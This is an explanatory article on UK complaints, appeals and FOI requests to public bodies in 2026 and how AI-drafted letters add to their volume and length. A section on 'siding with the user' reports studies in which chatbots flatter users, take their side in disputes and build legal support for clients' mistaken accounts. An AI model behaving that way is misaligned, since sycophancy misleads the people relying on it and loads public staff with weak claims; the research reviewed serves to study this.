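# AI chatbots as a "free lawyer" for complaints to UK public bodies in 2026

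## What was reported in November 2026, and how do complaints to UK public bodies work?

People in the United Kingdom can use an AI chatbot to write a complaint to a council, a school, a government department or any other public body. A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers typed requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which has learned from a huge amount of text which words tend to follow others, so its prose is fluent even when the content is wrong. Someone whose bins haven't been emptied for a month can describe the problem in two sentences and a minute later have a formal letter with headings, legal terms and a list of demands. An "AI-drafted submission" is any complaint, request or appeal that a chatbot wrote wholly or partly and a person then sent.

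*Council warns residents of AI complaint risks* (Thomas, 2026) cites a 2026 Ipsos survey in which 58% of Britons had used generative AI (software that produces text or images on request) and about 35% used AI tools every week.

In November 2026, the national press reported on how these letters affect the people who must answer them. It used the term "AI clog" to describe how large amounts of AI-drafted correspondence slow organisations down.

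### The reports of 8 and 9 November

The Guardian ran the story on Sunday 8 November, and other outlets carried its main claims that day and the next. Its most quoted source was Hollie Wickens, a senior caseworker for a Labour MP. Caseworkers take up constituents' problems with councils, benefit offices and other bodies. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies' Workload*, about half the emails to that office now involve some form of AI. "It started as a trickle in 2024 and now it's an onslaught," Wickens told The Guardian. She said such emails make the team's work take longer.

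Deborah Evans, chief executive of the council lawyers' association LLG, gave a similar account, which the Russian daily Коммерсантъ (Kommersant) relayed under the heading *The Guardian* (2026). She saw the same problems in every sector, and called AI an excellent tool for getting things done quickly that can also produce a very professional-sounding complaint. The same report attributes a more technical term, "agentic flooding", to researchers at the Hertie School in Berlin, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the research organisation GovAI. It means a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI, that strains a public service.

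The phrase "free lawyer" comes from the headline of a TechRadar article published on 9 November, *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'*, where it appears in quotation marks. TechRadar reported that complaints had "exploded in both number and length", that staff had growing workloads and no extra budget, and that many public servants blamed chatbots. It also warned that people trust a chatbot to write an irrefutable complaint and forget that it can hallucinate, which means presenting false content, such as a court case that does not exist, as fact.

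Most of the numbers in circulation are estimates. The clearest exception is a count from Transport for London, the capital's transport authority, which received 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26. That was a record, 5% above the previous peak, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported in *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026). A 5% rise is rather small to be called an "onslaught". The figure also includes requests written without a chatbot, so it doesn't show how many people used one.

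The other figures depend on the judgement of people who do the work or represent those who do. Wickens's "half" describes one office out of 650. The GMB union, which represents MPs' staff, said that caseloads had at least doubled in some offices, without specifying how many. Retellings of the council lawyers' claim about length differ. In 凤凰网's version, most complaints are ten times as long as before and the longest known one ran to about 200 pages. In BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*, two-page complaints are "often" ten times longer, with "some" reaching 200 pages. A two-page letter that grows tenfold is 20 pages long, so 200 pages is an extreme case in both versions.

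BriefTea also changed Wickens's description of the emails from involving some AI to being "written by" AI, which is a much stronger claim. An email involves AI even if a constituent wrote it alone and only asked a chatbot to fix the spelling. Someone who reads an inbox every day is well placed to notice that the letters have changed, but less able to judge the exact share that involve AI, because text pasted from a chatbot usually carries no label.

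### Reports from individual councils

Several councils had described the same thing in the weeks before the Guardian's November story, mostly in their own documents. This makes the story more credible than it would be if it relied only on the newspaper's interviews.

On 30 September, Eichler (2026) reported in *Wiltshire Council turns to AI as complaints surge* that Wiltshire was exploring AI tools to help it respond to a "dramatic jump" in complaints. A week later, Wallace (2026) described a change to Ceredigion council's complaints policy, in west Wales, in *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints*. At the end of October, Lewis (2026) covered Rhondda Cynon Taf, in the south Wales valleys, in *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*. The council's annual report on social services complaints noted an increase in the likely use of AI, which staff had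 inferred. According to Lewis, the council found this consistent with its other processes.

Newport City Council, also in Wales, followed on 16 November. Thomas (2026) reported in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to 'volume and complexity' of staff workload* that a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints was "only growing" and posed a wider challenge to the public sector. Newport had anticipated this in its new complaints policy, which Thomas had covered in August. The policy treats the use of AI as "a personal choice" but makes residents responsible for the accuracy of what they send. It also lets the council use AI to draft its own letters, while officers investigate each complaint and decide its outcome.

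### Where a grievance can go

How a public body must handle a long letter depends on whether it contains a complaint, an appeal or a freedom of information (FOI) request. A complaint is a statement that the body acted badly or failed to act. An appeal challenges a particular decision before a body or tribunal with power to change it. An FOI request asks for recorded information. If one letter contains all three, staff have to separate them because each has its own rules and deadlines. The aim of a complaint or an appeal is redress, which means putting right a wrong through an apology, a corrected decision, a payment or a change of practice.

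The main routes, listed below, are all free to the citizen up to and including the tribunals, though an authority may charge for photocopies and postage when it answers an FOI request. None has a general legal limit on how much a person can write, but an online form may cap the number of characters, a tribunal judge can direct a party to be brief, and some bodies have started to set word limits.

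| Route | Who answers first | Time allowed for the answer | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to an English council | The council, in two stages | 10 working days, then 20, from acknowledgement | Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman |
| Council parking penalty, England and Wales | The council | 56 days for a formal challenge | Independent adjudicator |
| Benefit decision by the Department for Work and Pensions | The department, which reconsiders | No statutory deadline | First-tier Tribunal |
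| Special educational needs decision, England | The council, as the other party in an appeal | The tribunal's timetable | First-tier Tribunal decides; Upper Tribunal on points of law |
| FOI request | The authority that holds the information | 20 working days | Internal review, Information Commissioner, First-tier Tribunal |
| Letter to an MP | The MP's casework team | None | The MP may write to the body or a minister |
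| Objection to a planning application | No individual reply; the council weighs it when deciding | None owed to the objector | No appeal for objectors; judicial review only |

#### Complaints to councils

English councils use the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Complaint Handling Code*. The Code is advice and guidance, and the ombudsman expects a council that departs from it to have a good reason.

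Public bodies first sort the complaints they receive. Buckinghamshire Council's *Complaints and Feedback Policy* gives a typical list of checks: whether the complaint is actually a request for a service, such as collecting a missed bin; whether the sender is eligible to complain; whether the procedure covers the subject; and whether staff could settle the matter quickly. A complaint that passes these checks goes to the most appropriate person.

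The deadlines from then on are counted in working days. The council has five days to acknowledge the complaint and ten more to answer it in full. A resident who is still unhappy can ask for stage 2 without giving reasons. The council then has five days to acknowledge the request and another twenty to give its final response, and a different person must consider the complaint. These deadlines add up to 40 working days, or eight weeks. If the case is complex, the council can extend the first answer by up to ten days and the final one by up to twenty, which brings the total to about fourteen weeks. It can take longer than that only with good reason.

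The most important provision for AI-drafted letters is that, under the Code, councils "should address all points raised in the complaint" and give clear reasons for their decisions. If a chatbot expands a single grievance into twenty-five numbered points, the council should answer all twenty-five in the same ten days it would have for one, unless it extends the time. A second officer may have to go through them all again at stage 2. If the resident raises new but related issues before the first response goes out, that response should normally cover them too.

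The Code does not cover some complaints about children's services, adult social care and public health, for which Parliament has set separate procedures. By law, adult social care complaints have only one stage, but according to *Complaint Handling Guides Launched*, a bulletin for councils, some councils were unaware of the legislation and kept running two. The Code also does not cover complaints about the behaviour of elected councillors. Schools run their own procedures, and in England a parent who has exhausted one normally turns to the Department for Education.

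#### Ombudsmen in the four nations

An ombudsman is a free, independent service that examines complaints a public body has not resolved. The right ombudsman depends on where the person lives and which body they are complaining about.

In England, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman handles complaints about councils and care providers, the Housing Ombudsman handles those about social landlords, and the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman handles those about the NHS. The last also covers UK government departments, wherever in the UK the complainant lives. A tenant complaining about both repairs and council tax may need two ombudsmen, which is one reason the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman aligned its Code with the Housing Ombudsman's.

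Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each have one main ombudsman for councils, health bodies and social housing: the Scottish Public Services Ombudsman, the Public Services Ombudsman for Wales and the Northern Ireland Public Services Ombudsman. Complaints reach them through procedures much like the English one, but the first stage is shorter in Scotland and Northern Ireland, at five working days. Complainants normally have a year from learning of the problem to approach an ombudsman, but in Northern Ireland the limit is six months from the body's final answer. The ombudsmen have no fixed statutory deadline for a decision.

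In a small Newport case, a man identified as Mr B complained to the council about money debited from his wife's account. The council wrote back but never logged a formal complaint. In February 2026 the Public Services Ombudsman for Wales (2026) found that this had caused frustration and uncertainty. The ombudsman settled the case without an investigation, and the council agreed to apologise and issue a proper complaint response within two weeks. A council that has replied can still end up before the ombudsman if it has not followed its procedure, so staff cannot safely treat a tiresome letter as ordinary correspondence.

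The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales also handles complaints about councillors' conduct. Its *Communication about your code of conduct complaint* says that many complainants now submit material written with the help of AI, and advises them to verify it first.

#### Appeals to tribunals

A complaint is a poor way to overturn a decision that carries a right of appeal, and an ombudsman will usually decline such a case. Citizens have deadlines here too.

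A driver who gets a council parking penalty in England or Wales can make a formal challenge, known as representations, within 28 days of the notice sent to the vehicle's owner. If the council does not answer within 56 days, the law treats it as having accepted the challenge. If it refuses, the driver has a further 28 days to appeal to an independent adjudicator. The council's 56-day deadline is unusually strong, because in most of the other routes a late response leads only to criticism of the body and an apology to the citizen.

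Benefit claimants start with "mandatory reconsideration", in which the Department for Work and Pensions reviews its own decision. They normally have one month to ask for it, and another month after the result to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. In England, an education, health and care plan sets out a child's special support. Parents who dispute a council's decision about a plan have two months from the decision letter or one month from a mediation certificate to appeal, whichever ends later. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own tribunals for school support, and Scotland has a separate appeal system for the benefits the Scottish Government pays.

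These tribunals were already under pressure. In *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, Guy and Tomlinson (2026) note record backlogs in administrative appeals and a similar trend among the ombudsmen, and ask whether AI partly explains them.

#### Freedom of information requests

An FOI request needs only a name, a postal or email address for the reply, and a description of the information wanted. The requester does not have to give a reason or cite the law. Authorities may refuse a request that would cost too much to answer, but the limit applies to the work of finding the information, so a long request for something simple can still fall within it.

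If the authority refuses or ignores the request, the requester asks it for an internal review. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, official guidance allows 20 working days for this, and up to 40 in difficult cases. After that, the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, who oversees the law, and either side can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal within 28 days of the Commissioner's decision. Scottish public bodies come under a separate Act, overseen by the Scottish Information Commissioner. That Act sets the limit for a review at 20 working days, and the only appeal from the Commissioner's decision is to the Court of Session on a point of law. The court charges fees, and few people would go there without a lawyer.

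The Scottish Information Commissioner reminds people who use AI that public bodies also have a duty to advise and assist them, including with the wording of a request, and suggests that they speak to the body. The Commissioner warns that requests written by a chatbot can come across as abrupt, demanding or even rude. According to 凤凰网, the UK Information Commissioner's Office is concerned that AI-generated requests tend to be long and repetitive and may include irrelevant commentary or invented material, so that staff struggle to see what the person wants to know.

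#### MPs and planning objections

An MP has no legal duty to answer a constituent and no deadline for replying, but most MPs' offices try to answer everyone because constituents are voters. An MP cannot overturn a council's decision but can write to the council or a minister, and a more senior person often reads a letter from an MP. MPs also have a formal role in the complaints system, because the 1967 Act that created the Parliamentary Ombudsman required complaints about government departments to be referred by an MP.

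When someone applies for planning permission, neighbours and others can comment, normally for at least 21 days in England. The council must consider relevant planning points, such as traffic or loss of light. It need not reply to each objector, but a planning officer still has to read the objections and find those points. Long or repetitive objections take more time to read, but the length and repetition should not give them more weight. If the council grants permission, objectors cannot appeal. Their remaining option is judicial review, a High Court challenge to the lawfulness of the decision, which is expensive and must begin within six weeks.

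### Why people seldom used a lawyer

Most of these routes were meant for people acting alone. Buckinghamshire Council asks complainants only what has gone wrong, how it has affected them or others, and what they would like the council to do. A good answer fits in a paragraph, and citing a statute gives a complaint no advantage under the procedure.

Cost also discourages people from hiring a lawyer. An hour of a solicitor's time often costs more than a disputed parking penalty, legal aid does not normally cover a complaint to a council, and people who win can rarely recover their lawyer's fee. The Legal Ombudsman's *How do we sort out problems?* gives an example of this last problem, although that service handles complaints about lawyers, not public bodies. People can use the service without a professional, but those who hire one may have to pay a fee, and the ombudsman can almost never tell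 the other side to refund it.

So people wrote their own letters, or got help from a friend, a charity such as Citizens Advice, or a local councillor. Plenty presumably gave up. An article in Local Government Lawyer, a trade publication for council solicitors, accepts that generative AI can help people who have found formal correspondence difficult, but notes that public bodies have legal duties to consider, verify and meaningfully answer what they receive. "Free lawyer" is a slightly misleading name, because people hardly ever used a paid lawyer at the complaints stage. Lawyers are more common in special educational needs appeals, where the evidence is technical and the support can be worth tens of thousands of pounds a year, and they are almost indispensable in judicial review.

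## How does a chatbot make complaining easier?

Scholars of public administration call the effort of dealing with government "administrative burden". Following a 2015 article by Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, they usually divide it into three costs. Learning costs are the work of finding out what the rules are and whether they apply to you. Compliance costs are the time and money spent on forms, letters, evidence and deadlines. Psychological costs are the stress, stigma and loss of control that people feel.

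These burdens affect what people do. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) collects American evidence on food assistance. More people took part in states that simplified the application and asked claimants to renew less often, and 27% of the people who probably qualified but hadn't claimed gave stigma as a barrier. Those findings concern benefits, but making a complaint involves the same kinds of burden, often for a smaller reward.

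### What a chatbot removes from each cost

In an invented example, a council pays a woman every month so that she can buy care for her father, but two payments fail to arrive.

She first has to find out who handles her complaint, which depends on the service and the part of the UK. A chatbot will usually suggest an organisation. Martin Rosenbaum, a freedom of information specialist, tried several popular chatbots and reports in *Generative complaints* that they explain how to complain, name the organisation to write to and offer a draft. She then has to check the council's policy on care payments, which may run to dozens of pages. She can paste it into the chatbot and ask which paragraphs are relevant to her.

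She then needs grounds for her complaint, and finding them is probably the step closest to a lawyer's work. She knows the money didn't come and nobody rang her back. A chatbot can turn this into faults a complaints officer will recognise, such as delay, poor communication and failure to follow the council's own policy.

Writing the letter is itself a compliance cost, and there is some direct evidence that people ask chatbots to help with it. The law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026, and 77 of them shared real conversations with chatbots about legal problems. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* lists help with drafting among the most frequent requests. Some people wanted a complaint they had written made "more impactful" or friendlier, and others asked for a whole letter from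 scratch. The participants chose which chats to share, and many of the disputes were with shops, landlords or employers, so the chats are better evidence of the range of requests than of how common each one is.

If the council refuses, the woman can paste its reply into the chatbot and ask which of her points the council failed to answer, where she can take the complaint next and by when. A refusal used to mean starting the work again, but with a chatbot the second letter takes about as little effort as the first.

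Psychological costs are harder to measure. One participant in the JUSTICE study, whom a bailiff had contacted about council tax on a former home, asked the chatbot for a phone script. Others told it that they felt "lost and powerless". Someone with a possible medical negligence claim wanted to know whether the chatbot agreed with them. Reassurance may decide whether someone sends a justified complaint, but it can also encourage unjustified ones.

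Most of this help existed before chatbots, but it was seldom available all in one place and at any hour. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes chatbots as combining interpretation, composition, translation and summarising, but does not claim that they eliminate the burden or give reliable advice. The woman must still find her bank statements, check the draft against what happened, send it and wait.

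### When is a complaint worth the trouble?

A simple model from economics links these costs to the number of complaints. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, use it to explain why AI might raise demand: people submit a request when the benefit they expect is greater than the cost of submitting it. In symbols, a person complains when

p × B > c

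Here p is the chance of success, B is what success is worth to the person, and c is the burden of submitting, including time and worry. Dividing both sides by B gives p > c ÷ B, so complaining is worth it only if the chance of success is above c ÷ B.

One of the prompts the Law Gazette reprinted from the JUSTICE study asked for "help with a legal reasoning on a disputed parking fine". To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a council gives 100 drivers a £70 penalty each. They all value their time at £14 an hour, and their chances of winning are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Challenging the penalty by hand takes three hours, or £42 of a driver's time. With a chatbot it takes one hour, or £14, and the driver spends most of that hour photographing the road sign, checking the draft and using the council's website.

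| | By hand | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a challenge (c) | £42 | £14 |
| Minimum chance of winning (c ÷ B) | 60% | 20% |
| Drivers who challenge | 40 | 80 |
| Challenges that succeed | 32 | 48 |
| Challenges that fail | 8 | 32 |

A driver with a 50% chance of success can expect to gain £35 from a challenge. That is less than the £42 of effort a challenge takes without a chatbot but more than the £14 it takes with one, so the chatbot brings in drivers who had a good case but no time. It also brings in drivers with a 25% chance, who can expect to gain £17.50. Of the 40 extra challenges, 16 succeed and 24 fail. The council has to answer 80 challenges instead of 40, and the success rate falls from 80% to 60%, but the number of drivers who have a wrong penalty cancelled rises from 32 to 48.

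Nobody knows how the chances of success are spread across UK complaints, so nobody knows how many of the newcomers have good cases. The general direction of the model has more support. Schmitz and colleagues cite a Boston app for requesting city services, which led to 33% more reports. They also describe German social courts, which hear benefit disputes. Claimants there now respond more often to refusals where a lot of money is at stake, because responding has become easy, but there is no evidence that their chance of success has risen.

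In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied civil complaints filed in American federal courts by people without a lawyer and flagged those whose style resembled AI writing. Among complaints written freely instead of on a court form, 79.4% of the flagged ones came from first-time filers, compared with 70.2% of the rest. "First-time" means only that the name had not appeared earlier in the sample. The study suggests that as drafting gets easier, legal merit may matter less in the decision to file, so people file both sound and marginal cases. The data show an association but can't establish that chatbots caused it.

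The model leaves a good deal out. Few people make this calculation, and stigma or dread can stop someone from claiming a large amount that they would almost certainly get. Schmitz and colleagues accept this about individuals but argue that the model often describes a whole population well. B also isn't always money. Many complainants want an apology, or want to stop the same thing happening to someone else, and an angry person may happily spend three hours on a £10 dispute. Losing can also cost money, and a chatbot doesn't change that. English councils normally halve a parking penalty for drivers who pay quickly, and a driver who continues to the formal stage usually gives up that discount.

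The formula leaves out the burden on the recipient. A driver who saves two hours of writing has no reason to consider how long an officer will take to read the complaint.

Finally, drivers have to guess p, their chance of winning. A driver with a 10% chance should not challenge even when doing so costs only £14, because the expected gain is £7. If a chatbot leads that driver to believe the chance is 40%, the expected gain looks like £28 and the driver challenges. A chatbot can therefore encourage weak complaints in two separate ways, by making them easier to draft and by making people overconfident.

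### Why the letters are long and legalistic

Chatbots write long letters partly because people ask for strong ones. A request to make a complaint "more impactful" doesn't prompt a chatbot to shorten it, and the usual marks of a strong letter are headings, statutes, deadlines and a warning about what will happen next. Most people don't know that the bins policy is two paragraphs long and that the officer only needs the dates, so they have no reason to ask for a 100-word letter.

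A chatbot also makes it easy to complain at length. Someone writing without one stops when another paragraph no longer seems worth the effort. With a chatbot, the tenth argument takes as little effort as the first, so any argument that might help can stay in. English councils are supposed to address every point raised, which gives complainants another reason to raise them all. Cutting is now the laborious part, because to shorten a four-page draft sensibly, a person has to know which points matter, and they went to the chatbot for that knowledge.

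The American court data fit this account. Cohen-Sasson found a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words in the flagged free-form complaints, compared with 3.98 in free-form complaints from before ChatGPT. The flagging method looks at sentence length, vocabulary and variety of words but ignores citations, so flagged complaints don't have more of them by definition. On standard court forms the pattern reversed, with 4.44 citations per 1,000 words in flagged complaints and 5.79 in unflagged ones from the same period, so people seem to add more decorative legal citations when they write without a form.

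#### Siding with the user

A chatbot's tendency to take the user's side probably also adds to the length. Researchers call this tendency "sycophancy", which covers flattery, agreement and reluctance to criticise.

The cleanest experiment is in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026). It used 60 written disputes, over matters such as an overhanging tree or a loan, with one account from each party. The model always saw both accounts in full and had to choose a side. Only the order of the accounts and which one was labelled "my side" changed. On average, both models tested favoured whichever party was the user. The smaller one, Qwen2.5-7B, did so in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 was less extreme and sometimes leaned the other way. Instructions to be impartial didn't reliably help, and GPT-4.1 became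 biased against the user when told not to be sycophantic. It worked better to show the model the answer it gave when the parties had neutral names, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". A complainant could do something similar by describing the dispute as one between two strangers.

Both of those models are well behind the chatbots people used in 2026, but newer ones show similar behaviour. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through both their consumer websites and the direct connection that software developers use. Most earlier studies used only the developer connection, which complainants don't use. The researchers took posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and checked the chatbots' replies for four things: validating the user's behaviour, softening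 criticism, accepting the user's description of events, and telling both parties to the same quarrel that they weren't at fault.

| Chatbot | Sycophantic responses, consumer website | Sycophantic responses, developer connection |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek | 60.5% | 68.3% |

The percentages combine all four behaviours, some of which may be ordinary politeness. The fourth is harder to explain as politeness, since a chatbot that clears both sides has contradicted itself. DeepSeek did this in 43% of cases on its website and in 82.3% through the developer connection, so the consumer version is not always worse. The test also used private quarrels. The problem may be worse in a complaint about a council, because the chatbot has the complainant's account but nothing from the officer who made the decision.

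Complainants are often upset, too. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports experiments in which seven models held back negative judgements when the opinion or conduct was the user's own. Information about the user's emotional state strengthened this effect in most models. The models often avoided disagreement by declining to give a verdict, which an anxious person could easily take as agreement.

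The same habit takes a more elaborate form in legal work. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had 26 models interview simulated clients, whose stories came from real Chinese and American court cases, and then write a legal analysis. Experts had recorded where each client's beliefs differed from the court's findings. Models tended to start from the client's version and build legal support for it, which the researchers call "professionally packaged error". In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts but accepted the client's theory that wages were underpaid without first testing whether the client was entitled to the bonus.

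None of these experiments measured the length of complaint letters, so the link between a chatbot's agreement and longer letters is an inference. A sceptical friend would tell the driver to drop the point about human rights and keep the photograph of the hidden sign, while a chatbot that accepts both points will write a paragraph on each.

Users may not mind sycophantic replies. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that such replies made people more certain they were in the right and less willing to repair a quarrel. People also trusted the sycophantic models more. Developers train models partly on what users approve of, so users' approval can make models more sycophantic.

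### More letters and longer letters

A public body can therefore face more requests, more complex requests, or both. In their work on agentic flooding, the AI-driven surges that strain a public service, Schmitz and colleagues call a rise in the number of requests "quantitative flooding" and a rise in the complexity of each request, including its length, "qualitative flooding".

The flooding in the parking example is purely quantitative, with 80 challenges instead of 40. If the original 40 drivers had each sent ten pages instead of one, the flooding would have been purely qualitative, and a limit on the number of challenges per driver would not have reduced it. The same people can also send more requests when a chatbot writes the text. Local Government Lawyer suggests that some people may now send FOI requests to several public bodies at once.

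The researchers collected 84 possible cases from 11 countries in which an official or a reputable outside source had blamed AI for a surge. They classed 76 (90%) as qualitative, meaning that requests became more complex, and 50 (60%) as quantitative, meaning that their number grew. Both applied in 42 cases, so 34 were only qualitative and 8 only quantitative. Some submissions to the German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

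In 87% of the cases, a chatbot saved effort by writing text that sounded legally competent, and a person did everything else. The term "agentic flooding" is a little misleading here, because the study counts ordinary consumer chatbots as agents on the grounds that they typically have tools such as web search. Most of this flooding so far has involved people copying text into an email or a web form.

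### Programs that file by themselves

An AI agent in the stronger sense carries out a task without a person directing each step. With access to a driver's email and files, it could find the penalty notice, attach the photographs, complete the council's form, watch for the reply and send the next challenge before the deadline. Schmitz and colleagues list the tools this requires, including browser control, access to documents and scheduled tasks, and expect them to reduce the psychological burdens that remain when a chatbot only drafts the complaint. The user would no longer have to chase a late reply or open a refusal.

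In the parking example, suppose such an agent reduces the cost of a challenge to £3.50. Any driver with more than a 5% chance of winning would then file, so 95 of the 100 would challenge. Only about two of the 15 new challengers would win, because most drivers with decent cases would already have been challenging after the first fall in cost.

The study found no evidence yet of this more sophisticated use. Its volume figures end in 2025, and agents have improved since, but evidence from autumn 2026 still suggests that people are using chatbots to produce text. The complaints Newport described in November were "AI-assisted", and the conversations JUSTICE collected the previous winter were about questions, drafts and scripts. No UK public body appears to have reported a wave of complaints filed by software on its own.

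That is less reassuring than it sounds, because autonomous filing would be hard to see. Officials or experts usually found the cases in the study by noticing a change in the submissions, and chatbot prose is easy to notice. A form with short boxes looks the same whether a person or a chatbot fills it in. The 87% may therefore partly reflect what staff can spot.

Agents can still struggle with complicated logins and websites, and they can't attend appointments in person, but an ordinary complaint by email requires neither. Autonomous filing also has a ready business model. For years, claims management companies have sent in templated claims for delayed flights and personal injuries in return for a share of the money, and Schmitz and colleagues note that firms already advertise AI for similar purposes. If autonomous filing arrives this way, it will probably start with claims that pay enough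 to share, rather than complaints about problems like missed bin collections.

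## How far have complaints and requests risen, and how much of the rise is due to AI?

Three of the UK's main public ombudsmen saw their caseloads grow by between a quarter and a third in 2025–26, and freedom of information requests to government departments rose by about a fifth in 2025. AI has probably contributed to both increases, but nobody has measured its share, and some of the growth began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

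### Complaints to the ombudsmen

The largest count is of complaints about English councils. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services*, published in July 2026, reports 27,625 complaints received in 2025–26. That was 33% more than in 2024–25, when complaints had already risen by 16%. Local Government Lawyer reported 15,488 complaints and enquiries for 2022–23, so the total grew by about 78% in three years. Complaints rose in every service area in 2025–26, by between 23% for adult care and about 65% for benefits and tax.

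These figures include everyone who complained to the ombudsman, whether or not they had a case. The number of full investigations hardly changed, from 4,441 in 2024–25 (*Ombudsman publishes Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25*) to 4,335 in 2025–26 (Local Government Lawyer, *Ombudsman calls devolution and reorganisation “once-in-a-generation” chance to fix public services*). This doesn't show that the extra complaints were weak, because the ombudsman can only investigate as many cases as it has staff for. Still, the 33% figure measures how many people asked for help, and is a poor guide to how often councils were at fault.

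In December 2025 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025) brought together figures from six offices.

| Ombudsman | What the figure counts | 2024–25 | Rise since 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary and Health Service | Complaints accepted for a first investigation | 9,692 | 25% |
| Local Government and Social Care | Decisions after an initial assessment | 12,611 | 25% |
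| Housing | Determinations, meaning formal decisions on cases | 7,082 | 42% |
| Scotland | Complaints that reached a preliminary investigation | 3,065 | 39% |
| Wales | Properly made complaints about public services | 3,232 | 16% |
| Northern Ireland | Complaints received | 1,333 | 27% |

All six figures rose, but each office counted something different, so the table can't show where demand grew fastest. At the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, for example, assessment decisions rose by 25% in those two years, while complaints received rose by about 34%. The number of decisions also depends on staffing, because an office that hires caseworkers to clear a backlog will decide more cases even if no more people complain.

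Press coverage in November said the Housing Ombudsman's cases had grown from 2,600 in 2022 to about 7,000. The second figure is consistent with the 7,082 determinations in the table, but the first is well below the 5,000 determinations that the same briefing gives for 2022–23. The 2,600 may come from an earlier year or a narrower measure. Determinations rose 42% over two years, compared with the rise of about 170% implied by the press figures, and even the 42% partly reflects how fast the office worked.

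Growth then sped up elsewhere too. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales received 4,183 complaints about public services in 2025–26, up 29% in one year, and complaints about health boards rose by 42%. Rebecca Hilsenrath, chief executive of the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, told MPs in March 2026 that the number of complaints leading to an investigation would rise by more than 25% that year (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, *The work and performance of the PHSO*, 2026). In its funding request, the office put the rise since 2022–23 at 64% (Beyond the Vote, *Main Estimates Memoranda for 2026-27*, 2026). If that figure counts complaints at the same stage as the table, it implies growth of about 31% in the last year. The office raised its threshold for taking on a case in November 2025, so demand may have grown by more than this.

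### Freedom of information requests

Central government bodies received 94,526 FOI requests in 2025, 14% more than in 2024 and the most since records began in 2005 (Markson, 2026, *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*). This total is a poor measure of AI's effect because a transfer of old military files distorted it.

The total number of FOI requests in 2024 was also a record, up 18%, and almost 90% of that increase came from The National Archives, according to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2025). In 2021 the Ministry of Defence began moving about 9.7 million service personnel records to the archive. The ministry had treated requests for these files as routine business, but at the archive they count as FOI requests, so a request for a grandfather's army record now appears in the statistics.

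*Asking for more* (Rosenbaum, 2026) avoids this problem by counting only requests to government departments. Departments received 46,545 requests in 2025, up 21% from 38,536. They accounted for about 70% of the 2025 increase across central government, so this time requests really did jump.

The jump doesn't seem to have continued. Departments received 11,517 requests in the first quarter of 2026, only 2% more than a year earlier, according to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026). (The total for all central bodies fell by 10%, but the archive accounted for all of that fall.) Departments had already received about 11,300 requests in the first quarter of 2025, well above the 2024 quarterly average of 9,600. Some quarters are always busier than others, but much of the jump had apparently happened by spring 2025. People kept using chatbots after that, so if AI caused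 the jump, it may already have had most of its effect on the number of requests to departments. Alternatively, something else may have caused the jump.

Transport for London received a record 4,769 requests in 2025–26, up 19% from the 4,005 reported for 2024–25 in its *Minutes of the Audit and Assurance Committee* (2025). Newspapers associated the record with AI, but requests had already come within 5% of that level at their previous peak in 2023–24. The authority received many complex requests that year about the expansion of London's Ultra Low Emission Zone, which charges drivers of more polluting vehicles. This controversial policy probably helped cause the earlier peak.

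Most FOI requests go to councils, hospitals, police forces and other local bodies. Nobody collects the totals for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but some bodies publish their own figures. Pembrokeshire County Council's *Freedom of Information/Environmental Information Regulations* page shows 858 completed requests in 2022 and 1,253 in 2025. Growth slowed every year, from 20% to 14% to 7%, and the council completed 588 requests in the first half of 2026, slightly below the pace of 2025. At Berkshire Healthcare, an NHS trust, requests fell from 181 in April to June 2025 to 98 in the same months of 2026. Two bodies can't represent thousands, but they show that the rise is not universal.

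### The evidence that AI is responsible

Before he looked at the government statistics, Rosenbaum used FOI requests to get three years of monthly figures from twelve complaints bodies, which he published in *Generative complaints*. Monthly data can show roughly when a rise began, which annual totals often hide, but they also reflect one-off disruptions. The Pensions Ombudsman's cases dropped and then rose sharply in mid-2023 because its online form had been unavailable and people rushed to complain when it came back. The twelve series have many other ups and downs, but Rosenbaum found a broad upward trend.

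Complaints have also risen at bodies that deal with private businesses. The Legal Ombudsman received more than 14,000 complaints in 2025–26, up 37%, according to Solicitor News' *Legal Ombudsman hit by 37% surge in complaints*. That is slightly more than the 33% increase for councils, and worse service from councils and hospitals can't explain why more people complain about their solicitors. Data protection complaints to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which can concern companies as well as public bodies, rose from about 42,300 to 76,700, Local Government Lawyer reported.

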